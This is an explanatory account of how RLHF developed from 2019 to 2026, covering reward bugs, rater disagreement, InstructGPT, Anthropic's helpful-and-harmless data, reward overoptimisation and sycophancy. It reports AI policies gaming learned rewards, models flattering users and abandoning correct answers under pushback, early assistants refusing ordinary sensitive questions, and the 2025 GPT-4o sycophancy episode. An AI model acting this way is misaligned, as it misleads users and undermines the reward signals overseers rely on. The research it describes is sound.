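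All these percentages come from the same pool of raters that supplied the training data. Ziegler and colleagues call such evaluation "perilous" because it shows only that the model learned to please those raters, not that their judgements capture what matters. The risk seems small for a style as easy to recognise as cheerfulness, and readers can check the published samples.

### The reversed sign

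During the project, a change to the code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. Normally this would have produced gibberish. Reversing the whole of R turns the penalty into a bonus for moving away from the reference model, and most text far from the reference model is nonsense. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, and the two reversals cancelled. In effect, the policy maximised

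$$-r(x,y) - \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big]$$

A response that scored −2 and had become 20 times more likely now earned 1.7, as much as a response that scored 2 had earned before. The penalty still kept the text fluent, while the reward favoured whatever raters liked least. Raters had instructions to mark down sexually explicit text very heavily, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when it was continuing an innocent passage.

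The researchers were asleep and didn't discover the problem until training had finished. They suggest giving raters a way to halt training when they see such output, like the cord Toyota's factory workers can pull to stop the production line. The reward model had accurately learned what raters found offensive, so it was just as useful for producing offensive text as for avoiding it. A broken reward that contained no information would have done much less harm.

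### Summaries that copy

Summarization took far more data. The main models used 60,000 human choices, and the team kept collecting choices as the policy changed. Raters preferred the resulting summaries to those of the untuned model on 96% of Reddit posts and 91% of news articles. They also preferred them to those from a GPT-2 model given supervised fine-tuning on human-written summaries, on 97% and 80%, respectively. The researchers were worried to find that raters also preferred the model's summaries to the human-written ones, on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles.

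However, the model lost to a program that copies the first three sentences of the text, winning only 45% of the time on Reddit posts and 40% on news articles.

The model had become what Ziegler and colleagues call a "smart copier", building its summaries mostly from whole sentences of the original. The table shows the share of copied sentences, calculated from OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). It also shows how many summaries in a sample of 30 the researchers judged accurate, meaning that the original text supported everything in them.

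| Model | Reddit: sentences copied | Reddit: accurate | News: sentences copied | News: accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 | 4% | 6 of 30 | 8% | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3% | 8 of 30 | 16% | 19 of 30 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then 60,000 choices | 6% | 11 of 30 | 30% | 20 of 30 |
| 60,000 choices only | 71% | 26 of 30 | 98% | 29 of 30 |

People who wrote summaries copied only 1% of their sentences from the source in the Reddit summaries and 3% in the news summaries.

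The fine-tuned model was somewhat selective about what it copied. On Reddit, it began its summary with the first three words of the post 28% of the time, but almost never when the post began with a greeting such as "hi" or "hello". The untuned model also skipped greetings, so the fine-tuned model may not have learned this from the raters.

The method may not always lead to copying. When Hugging Face's engineers reproduced the project in 2023, their results on the style tasks closely matched the original. On summaries, the reward rose as expected, but they had difficulty reproducing the smart copier, and their model overfitted in some other way. They had replaced some lost data and found the training slow and brittle, so this is only weak evidence against the original result.

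### Two explanations

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the copying. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The instructions said that a summary is bad if it includes information missing from the text, but didn't prohibit copying. The untuned model sometimes copied sentences, raters chose them because they were accurate, and training made copying more common. On this account, the raters followed their instructions. The models that paraphrased often swapped names or joined unrelated sentences, and readers may well prefer copied sentences to ones with such errors.

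Böhm and colleagues saw the same weakness in a different system. Given an article in which the boxer Pacquiao promises to be on time after Mayweather turned up late, it attributed the promise to Mayweather.

But accuracy can't easily explain why raters rejected summaries written by people, which OpenAI's researchers found accurate and thought captured the overall message better. The researchers' other explanation is that raters wanted to work fast. Checking whether a summary is true requires reading the article carefully, so raters could save time with the rule "if the summary copies, then select it," which takes only a moment to apply.

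This explanation is an inference from the win rates, and it probably fits the news articles better than the Reddit posts. One human-written Reddit summary reads, in full, "Emma music gud yes very love magic", and a careful rater could prefer almost any other summary to it. But jokes by Reddit users can't explain why many human-written news summaries also lost.

If raters did use the shortcut, the reward model worked as intended. It learned to predict their choices, and the policy learned to produce what they chose. The robot hand of 2017 fooled raters who couldn't see the depth of the scene. Here the raters could have checked the whole article, but their choices didn't show whether they had judged carefully or quickly. Later experiments tested more directly whether policies learn to exploit raters' weaknesses.

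One advantage of Böhm and colleagues' study was that the people who judged the final summaries had not supplied the training ratings. They trained the same summariser once on ROUGE and once on their learned reward, and asked three people to rate the results for 20 news articles. The learned reward gave the better summary for 75% of the articles and ROUGE for 15%. However, the reward only affected which sentences their systems extracted from the article, so the experiment couldn't test whether a learned reward encourages copying.

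### How often raters agreed

Ziegler and colleagues took a sample of the data and measured how often two people picked the same response out of four. Random guessing would give 25% agreement.

| Pair | Cheerful style | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a rater | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

The paper's text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and raters, but its table of agreement rates lists those figures as the agreement between pairs of raters.

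Even the researchers, who had designed the tasks and were trying to be consistent, disagreed almost four times in ten. Some disagreement was unavoidable because the four responses came from one model and were often very similar. On cheerfulness, raters agreed with the researchers at least as often as with each other, as expected if everyone was judging the same thing and making separate mistakes. Raters agreed with each other more than with the researchers on summaries, which would happen if they shared a rule that the researchers didn't follow. This is only weak evidence, since the figures involving researchers come from just 100 questions per task and have a margin of about five points.

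When raters disagree, the usual remedy is to collect several answers and average them. Averaging reduces the errors that raters make independently, but if most of them reward copying, it does not correct that bias.

Ziegler and colleagues thought that part of the trouble was asking raters to choose the best of four summaries. A rater can often say whether one summary is grammatical, accurate, or complete. Choosing among four flawed summaries means deciding whether a missing point is worse than a clumsy sentence, and honest raters may disagree. This difficulty also makes careless raters hard to spot. The researchers suggested asking raters to describe or correct what is wrong with a summary, because people who disagree about which problem matters most may still agree that each problem is real.

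### Collecting choices while the model trains

Christiano and colleagues had concluded in 2017 that raters must keep comparing new behaviour as the policy improves, which is known as online data collection. The results on language tasks were more mixed. For the two writing styles, offline data, in which raters judged only the original model's continuations, worked as well as online data. For summaries, the online model beat the offline one on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, though the paper's text gives 71% for Reddit where its table gives 64%. The offline model's summaries were also often inaccurate. The researchers had too few runs to rule out luck. Training was random enough that a Reddit model trained on 60,000 choices won only 40% of the time against one trained on 30,000.

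The difference between the tasks probably comes from how far the policy has to move from the original model. The original model already writes cheerful sentences occasionally, so raters can choose them from among its continuations. A summariser that learns to copy nearly everything soon produces text unlike the original model's, and the reward model then has to score summaries unlike most of those it has seen.

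Online collection had other drawbacks. The system generated text, sent it to raters, retrained the reward model and trained the policy at the same time, so a fault in one part stopped everything. Answers had to come back in about half an hour, which left little time to check them. Scale AI tested its freelancers by mixing in questions whose answers several trusted raters had agreed on, but those questions used responses from the original model. As the policy changed, its responses looked increasingly different from these, and a rater could in principle tell which questions were tests. By the time the tests identified a poor rater, the reward model might already have trained on that person's answers.

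Ziegler and colleagues blamed data quality for the limits of their results and planned to collect choices in batches instead. Raters would judge a large set of responses at a slower pace. The team would train a reward model on these judgments and keep it fixed while training the policy. Raters would then judge a new set of responses from the improved policy.

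## From summaries to chat assistants, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI first tried collecting choices in batches for summarising Reddit posts, the more troublesome of its 2019 tasks. Over the next two years, OpenAI and Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI staff, extended the method to assistants that answer almost any written request. By the end of 2022, OpenAI had used it to train ChatGPT.

### Summaries again, with trained raters

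Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, wanted to close the gap between what raters chose and what researchers thought was good. They collected choices in batches, as planned in 2019, and retrained after each batch on everything gathered so far. They also answered raters' questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements with them on video calls.

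The team found its raters through Upwork, a freelancing platform, and two labelling firms, Scale and Lionbridge. It paid them by the hour rather than by the comparison. New raters practised on pairs of summaries the researchers had already compared. For some pairs, the team immediately told them which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept the raters who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

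Before reading a post, raters wrote down what they took each summary to mean, because someone who already knows the story can easily miss that a summary is ambiguous. They then read the post, chose between two summaries, and marked their confidence on a nine-point scale.

The published dataset contains 64,832 comparisons. About two-thirds of the posts concern relationships. The team first fine-tuned its models to imitate the summaries that posters wrote of their own posts. It then trained a reward model on the comparisons, and trained the policy using PPO with a KL penalty.

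Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the posters' own on 61% of posts, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. For the 6.7-billion-parameter version, the figure was about 70%. Its summaries were longer, which raters tended to prefer, and correcting for length reduced the figure to about 65%. Length explained about a third of its advantage over the supervised model of the same size. The 6.7-billion-parameter version also summarised news articles almost as well as a model fine-tuned for that task, without any training on news summaries.

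### Did the copying stop?

The 2019 model had copied most of its sentences from the source. Stiennon and colleagues measured copying differently, as the share of a summary's word pairs that also appear in the same order in the source. On Reddit, the figure was 46% for their 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons, 49% for the supervised model and 61% for the untuned one. On news articles, it was 51% for the model trained on comparisons and 57% for the supervised model. The smaller model trained on comparisons copied slightly more than its supervised counterpart, but neither came close to relying mainly on copying.

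It's less clear that closer contact with raters fixed the problem. The 2019 model that began with supervised fine-tuning also rarely copied from Reddit posts, and every policy in the 2020 project started from a supervised model. The 2020 models were also larger, and raters chose between two summaries instead of four. No experiment changed only the data collection.

Agreement between raters and researchers was high. On one set of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. Across the whole training set, raters agreed with researchers an estimated 73% of the time. These figures aren't comparable with those from 2019, because with only two summaries to choose from, random guessing gives 50% agreement.

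The team had trained the raters to reach this agreement. It defined the task as writing the best possible summaries "according to our judgments", and hired raters because the researchers couldn't make all the comparisons themselves. The figures suggest that the raters learned the researchers' standard, but they can't show whether Reddit readers would choose the same summaries.

The project also helps explain an odd result from 2019, when raters preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. The new raters also scored the first three sentences of a news article above its human-written summary. The researchers examined 20 cases with especially large gaps. In 13, the human summary left out a key point, often because its writer assumed that readers had seen the headline. In 10, it included information that wasn't in the article. The researchers concluded that these raters had judged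 sensibly, so the 2019 raters may also have had better reasons for their preference than saving time.

The reward model had learned some useful distinctions. When someone swapped the roles of the people in a summary, it scored the original higher about 97% of the time. But it was biased towards longer summaries. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the new version higher less than two-thirds of the time, while human judges preferred it about three-quarters of the time.

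Few people would have predicted from this paper that the method would become standard. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published the paper, recommended accepting it but wasn't sure it would attract a broad enough audience there.

### InstructGPT's three stages

In 2020, OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. It was trained to continue text, and often did so when people wanted something else. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it produced three more story assignments. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned to carry out such requests. InstructGPT wrote a story in response to the same prompt.

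OpenAI hired about 40 raters through Upwork and Scale AI. Candidates took a test of how well they recognised sensitive content, how often their rankings matched the researchers' and how well they answered delicate prompts. Raters had to write many of the first prompts themselves because customers rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions. Most of the prompts for the later stages came from customers trying early versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website.

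In the first stage, raters wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers.

In the second stage, raters ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four gives six pairs and a ranking of nine gives 36, so the reward model trained on roughly ten times as many pairs as prompts. These pairs overlap, because each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight of them. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together solved this and took less computation. The reward model had only 6 billion parameters, even when the team used it to train the 175-billion-parameter policy, because training a larger one could be unstable.

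In the third stage, the team used PPO on another 31,000 prompts, for which it needed no human answers or rankings. Training for the policy π maximised

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pretraining text}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

The first part is the reward minus the KL penalty, as in 2019, with the supervised model as the reference. The second part, weighted by γ, rewards the policy for continuing to predict ordinary text from pretraining. Without it, the policy got worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, a decline researchers call an alignment tax. Adding the second part recovered much of the lost performance, but increasing the KL penalty did not.

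### The small model that beat the large one

In the best-known result, raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. The published chart compares each model with the 175-billion-parameter supervised model, which the small InstructGPT beat more often than GPT-3 did. In direct comparisons of the largest versions, raters chose InstructGPT over GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions.

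The raters judged how well each model did what a customer had asked, and GPT-3 was more likely to miss the task altogether, so their preference for the small model doesn't mean that it knew more. Most of the test prompts came from people using InstructGPT, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the team repeated the test on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 and got similar results.

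InstructGPT also invented information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% vs. 41%) on tasks where the answer should have come from the prompt. It produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when both were asked to be respectful, but its answers were more toxic than GPT-3's when both were asked to be toxic. It showed no clear improvement on tests for social bias.

Some of its faults probably came from the raters' instructions. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that the result could not be predicted accurately and listed several factors that might matter. The researchers had told raters to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and suspect the reward model learned to favour hedging even when the answer is obvious.

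### "Who are we aligning to?"

Ouyang and colleagues devote a section of their paper to this question. They answer that the model follows the preferences of a particular group of paid workers, and they decline to call these preferences "human values".

The raters were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Most comparisons had only one rater, so the dataset rarely shows which prompts people would disagree about. The researchers also influenced the raters' choices by writing the instructions and settling difficult cases. OpenAI's customers supplied the requests used in training, and they weren't typical of the public either. For most of the project, they came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees.

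The raters also had to guess from the prompt alone what each customer wanted. A request to summarize a contract, for example, might come from a lawyer or a worried tenant. Customers also don't always want what is good for their own users. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a company that wants a model to keep people on its platform for as long as possible.

The researchers told raters to put helpfulness to the user first when producing the training data. For the final evaluation, they told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which the researchers said was what they really cared about. A rater following both sets of instructions could pick opposite answers to the same prompt without any change in personal preferences.

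To check whether the model had learned only the preferences of its 40 raters, the team hired a second group that had supplied no training data. These raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 by a similar margin, and agreed with one another 77% of the time although they had not taken the screening test. The team also divided its original raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the raters in their training data 72% of the time and those of the fifth group 70% of the time. The preferences therefore carried over to other raters, but the second group came from the same two hiring companies. Ouyang and colleagues say they are not claiming that they, their raters or their customers are the right source of preferences.

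### A dataset of helpful and harmful conversations

A month later, Anthropic published its own account of training an assistant, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Raters held live conversations in which they typed a message, chose between two replies, and continued from there. Each conversation produced about four comparisons on average.

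The team collected helpfulness and harmlessness data separately. For helpfulness, raters asked the model for advice or help with a task and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For harmlessness, they red-teamed the model, trying to provoke it into bad behaviour such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and picked the more *harmful* reply. The reward model then learned to give the more harmful reply a lower score.

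| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best of several replies, as scored by an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models trained by RLHF, updated about weekly | 22,000 | none |

Anthropic released the helpfulness data with the paper and the harmlessness data later. Researchers call the collection HH, for "helpful and harmless". Many later experiments use it, although the stability of its labels has since been questioned. Public data of this kind is still scarce. Lambert writes in his book on RLHF that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

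Bai and colleagues gave their raters much more freedom than OpenAI had, mostly letting them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. About 80% of the data came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and most of the rest from Upwork. Early on, about 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data. The team read raters' conversations to decide whom to keep, on the theory that people who write well and ask interesting questions also judge well. It didn't select raters for agreeing with the researchers.

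When the researchers later checked about 320 comparisons, they agreed with the raters only about 63% of the time. Agreement this low could come from mistakes or from different standards. Two people who share a standard and each pick the better reply three times in four will agree 62.5% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but people who judge carefully by different standards can also agree 63% of the time. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did, as one would expect if training had averaged out some of the raters' mistakes. However, the sample was small, and the researchers suspected it was unrepresentative.

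The team told raters that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect them to check many facts, and the raters often preferred replies with broken web links. The reward model had a similar weakness. In one test, it gave a polished explanation of American presidential elections a much higher score than an admission of not knowing the answer, even though the explanation had the wrong number of electors.

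### When helpful and harmless conflict

A reward model trained only on the helpfulness data did much worse than chance on the harmlessness data, and vice versa. The kind of detailed, practical reply that is usually better for a question about baking bread is usually worse for one about robbing a bank. Training on a mixture of the two datasets worked for both, especially with large models. When the team gave harmlessness ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the smallest model and by 1.5% for the largest.

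The policies had more trouble. Early versions gave the same exaggerated answer to any slightly sensitive question and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this to how they collected the harmlessness data. Raters had always continued with the more harmful reply, so the conversations got steadily worse and almost never contained an excellent response to a harmful request. The reward model therefore learned what to avoid, and a policy can avoid nearly all of it by refusing to answer.

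The researchers wanted the model to explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the person out of it, as a hostage negotiator might. The raters may have wanted this too, but none of the replies they chose between did it. Training on more helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem. The team planned to later ask raters for the best reply instead of the worst. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic switched to AI-written feedback for harmlessness.

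### Fresh comparisons every week

Anthropic also returned to online data collection, which OpenAI had given up after 2019. For about five weeks, the team retrained its reward models and policies roughly once a week and had raters evaluate the new policies. This avoided most of the complexity that had caused problems in 2019, because no model had to update while a rater was working.

The team did so because reward models became less reliable as replies improved. To test this, it split its comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy using only one of the two reward models. Both models' scores rose together at first. Later, the model used in training scored the policy higher than the other did, a sign that the policy was exploiting errors particular to that model. Comparisons between better replies might correct such errors, though raters' choices between those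 replies are also harder to predict. The final reward model agreed with the raters 74% of the time on replies from the initial model and 67% of the time on replies from the weekly models.

To test whether fresh data helped, the team trained two policies with the same settings and about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons each. One used only comparisons of the initial model's replies, while the other used an equal mixture from all three sources in the table. Raters clearly preferred the second policy. This is better evidence than OpenAI had in 2019, but the mixture also included replies that a reward model had selected, so the improvement can't be attributed to weekly retraining alone.

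The final assistant's replies beat those of professional writers in about 57% of comparisons, though Bai and colleagues advise treating this result with caution. Training also improved their larger models' scores on most standard tests but lowered those of small models. OpenAI had needed to mix pretraining text into its training to limit such losses.

### ChatGPT and the reasons the method spread

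OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The company said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in data collection. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and later ranked alternative replies. ChatGPT quickly became hugely popular. Supervised fine-tuning, followed by reward modeling and then reinforcement learning, became what Liu and colleagues call the typical way to train a modern language model.

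RLHF spread partly because it took little computation compared with pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues reported that pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, while supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 and the reinforcement learning stage took 60. A petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a machine that performs a million billion operations per second. With less than 2% of the original computation, OpenAI produced a model that its raters greatly preferred to GPT-3. The method also requires paid human labour. Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of hours of it for summaries alone, and Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 for preference data as a small one. That is expensive for a university, but a company that has just paid to pretrain a large model can afford it.

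All the OpenAI experiments also found gains over supervised fine-tuning alone. This is the best-supported reason, but the comparison wasn't entirely fair to supervised fine-tuning. The supervised summarisers had learned from summaries written by Reddit users, whereas the models trained with feedback also benefited from thousands of hours of careful human judgement. InstructGPT's final policy likewise drew on rankings for 33,000 prompts, which its supervised version had not used except to choose which version to keep. The experiments show that adding comparisons helps, but not that it helps more than spending the same money on better example answers. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this and say that collecting enough high-quality examples for a fair test would have been too expensive.

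The same gap weakens the common argument that judging an answer is easier than writing one. The argument is plausible, but none of the three projects timed people at both tasks or compared how much a model learned from an hour of each. Judging well wasn't easy either, since Stiennon's team had to train and supervise its raters closely, and Anthropic's raters, who had less guidance, often disagreed with the researchers.

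ChatGPT's success probably did more than any of these experiments to persuade other companies. freeCodeCamp, a site for people learning to program, credits InstructGPT with pioneering techniques that became a core part of ChatGPT and GPT-4. But ChatGPT was also free, easy to use and built on a newer model than the original GPT-3. OpenAI didn't release a version trained only with supervised fine-tuning, so nobody can say how much of ChatGPT's popularity came from the raters' comparisons.

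## What happens when a learned reward is optimised hard, 2020 to 2026

The developers of the 2022 assistants stopped training, or restrained it with a KL penalty, while raters still liked the results. A reward model that ranks ordinary answers well can still mislead a policy that trains on it for longer, because training favours high-scoring responses, and a response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Optimising harder against the reward model produces more of these overrated responses.

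The simplest search method, best-of-n sampling, needs no training. A policy writes n responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give an example using the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 responses, the winner was "A sponge", with a score of 0.23. Out of 100, it was a description of a tornado, with a score of 0.90. A much larger reward model gave the sponge 0.48 and the tornado −0.34. The small reward model overrated the tornado answer, but this error didn't affect the result until the sample was large enough to include such an answer.

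Random error alone would make optimisation less effective but would not lower quality. Suppose the score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread. A response that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, 1 point better than average, so selecting for higher scores always helps, but only half as much as the scores suggest. For quality to fall, the errors must get worse as responses become less like the ones raters compared. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may score extremely long answers higher still, although extra length eventually stops helping.

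### Summaries that raters rejected

In their 2020 work on Reddit summaries, Stiennon and colleagues deliberately tested what happens when training goes too far. They trained policies against an early version of their reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and asked raters to compare the resulting summaries with the posters' own. Raters liked the summaries more after light training. With further training, their approval fell even though the reward model predicted continued improvement. Eventually the reward model's predictions became negatively correlated with the raters' choices.

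The published samples from an overtrained policy are on topic but barely readable. One summary, about a man who wants to learn gymnastics, begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Many of the samples end in "pls halp" or something similar. These endings may exaggerate a weakness the researchers found separately. They added "What should I do?" to the end of human-written summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people aren't seeking advice. Their smaller reward model scored the altered version higher about two times in three.

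Hand-written measures fail in the same way. When the team used best-of-n sampling to optimise ROUGE, the word-overlap score, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the learned reward.

### Scaling laws for overoptimisation

Tracing such a curve precisely would take a huge number of human judgements. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher. The team used these labels to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies from the GPT-3 family against each proxy and measured the gold score during optimisation.

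Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. The average gold score R closely followed two formulas, one for best-of-n sampling and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constant a sets how fast quality rises at first, and b sets how fast the gains shrink. Their values differ between the two formulas and between reward models. The initial policy scores 0, and one unit is one standard deviation of the gold scores.

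For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n. If a = 1 and b = 0.25, values chosen for illustration, then n = 148 gives a divergence of 4, d = 2 and R = 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1, which is the peak. With n = 60,000, the divergence is 10, d is 3.16 and R falls to 0.66, so the answers are worse despite four hundred times as much sampling. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it at n = 60,000, where it predicted the gold score well.

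Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b, so quality peaked higher. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times did not. A larger policy gained less from training because it started out better, but it didn't overoptimise any faster.

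The gold model is only a stand-in for people, and in the riddle it scored an answer about potholes above the sponge. Within the experiment, no answer can fool it, because its scores define what counts as good. Gao and colleagues point out that their curves leave out any gap between raters' labels and what the raters want, and they cite the robot hand that only seemed to hold a ball. The curves measure the harm from learning raters' choices imperfectly, and any gap between those choices and what raters want would add to that harm.

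### The same curve without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model for a policy to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether over-optimisation still occurs with DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They trained Pythia models of three sizes, up to 6.9 billion parameters, on the Reddit summary comparisons with seven strengths of the KL constraint. GPT-4 judged the results against human-written summaries.

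Quality rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the reference model. With a loose constraint on this distance, most runs peaked after training on only a quarter of the data. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well. The 1-billion-parameter models deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

The researchers also measured how accurately each policy's probabilities, relative to the reference model's, predicted which summary the raters had chosen. Among models of the same size, this accuracy had no visible relationship with the quality of their summaries.

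Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the fact that many different policies can fit the same comparisons equally well. For example, a prompt might have three possible responses, where one rater preferred the first to the second, another preferred the second to the first, and nobody saw the third. If the reference model gives the first two equal probability, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the policy also gives them equal probability. A policy that gives them 50% each therefore fits the data as well as one that gives them 1% each and the unseen response 98%. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so training can move probability to text that no rater has judged. In a small simulated task, all three methods moved substantial probability to unseen sequences.

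### Longer answers

Training can also amplify a habit that raters share, such as choosing longer answers. In the 2020 project, the reward model undervalued improvements that shortened a summary. When an improvement lengthened the summary, the reward model scored the new version higher 89% of the time, as often as people chose it. Preferring length was reasonable there because summaries were limited to 48 tokens and a few more words could cover another important point, but it's less reasonable in a chat assistant with no such limit. Gao and colleagues mention optimised policies that wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

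DPO can also amplify the tendency towards longer answers. Rafailov and colleagues describe earlier work in which answers kept getting longer during training after their quality had stopped improving, and cite *A Long Way to Go* (2023) among the studies that link this to bias in the training data. In their own experiments, length explained much more of the change in a response's probability for the smallest model than for the larger ones. They suggest that a model with limited capacity relies on simple features such as length.

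### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five now-old assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27%. The assistants also praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it.

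The researchers tested whether raters had encouraged this by having GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more empathetic. A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted the raters' choices 71% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. No feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, but agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive. Raters also favoured truthful responses.

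Raters rewarded both truthful and flattering answers, so harder optimisation had mixed effects. Optimising responses against the reward model used for Claude 2 increased some forms of sycophancy and decreased others. Best-of-n sampling gave more truthful answers when the researchers added a request for truthfulness to the conversation that the reward model scored. The reward model could evidently distinguish truthful answers from flattering ones, but its ordinary scores didn't fully reflect the difference.

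Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when a bias among raters makes a policy more sycophantic. A simplified case shows the mechanism. Suppose a user states something false, and the initial model agrees with it 30% of the time. Raters choose the agreeing answer over a correction in 62% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the agreeing answer then scores log(0.62/0.38), or 0.49, more than the correction. If p is the rate of agreement before training, g is the gap in scores and β is the weight of the KL penalty, the ideal policy agrees at a rate q given by

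$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p}\; e^{\,g/\beta}$$

With β at 1, agreement rises from 30% to 41%. With β at 0.25, it rises to 75%, well above the share of raters who preferred the agreeing answer. The effect is small if the model almost never agrees to begin with. For example, a starting rate of 0.1% rises only to 0.7% with β at 0.25.

Training doesn't always increase agreement when raters favour the agreeing answer over most corrections, because the strength of each preference also matters. Suppose the agreeing answer beats each of nine corrections 55% of the time but loses to a tenth, excellent correction 99% of the time. The corrections then have a higher average score than the agreeing answer, so light training reduces agreement even though raters favour it over nine of the ten corrections.

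Shapira and colleagues tested their account on questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing responses and 64 corrections and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Best-of-n sampling made the model more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the others, as their account predicts.

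### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

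OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. The update added one based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it can favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. The company's early assessment was that these changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It did not report how much the thumbs data contributed.

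The person who presses the feedback button is usually the one who wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that feedback from these users produces more sycophantic rewards than feedback from independent raters, because users who build a misconception into their question will tend to choose the answer that confirms it. They haven't tested this, and OpenAI's experience is only suggestive, but a paid rater has less reason to feel flattered by praise for someone else's work.

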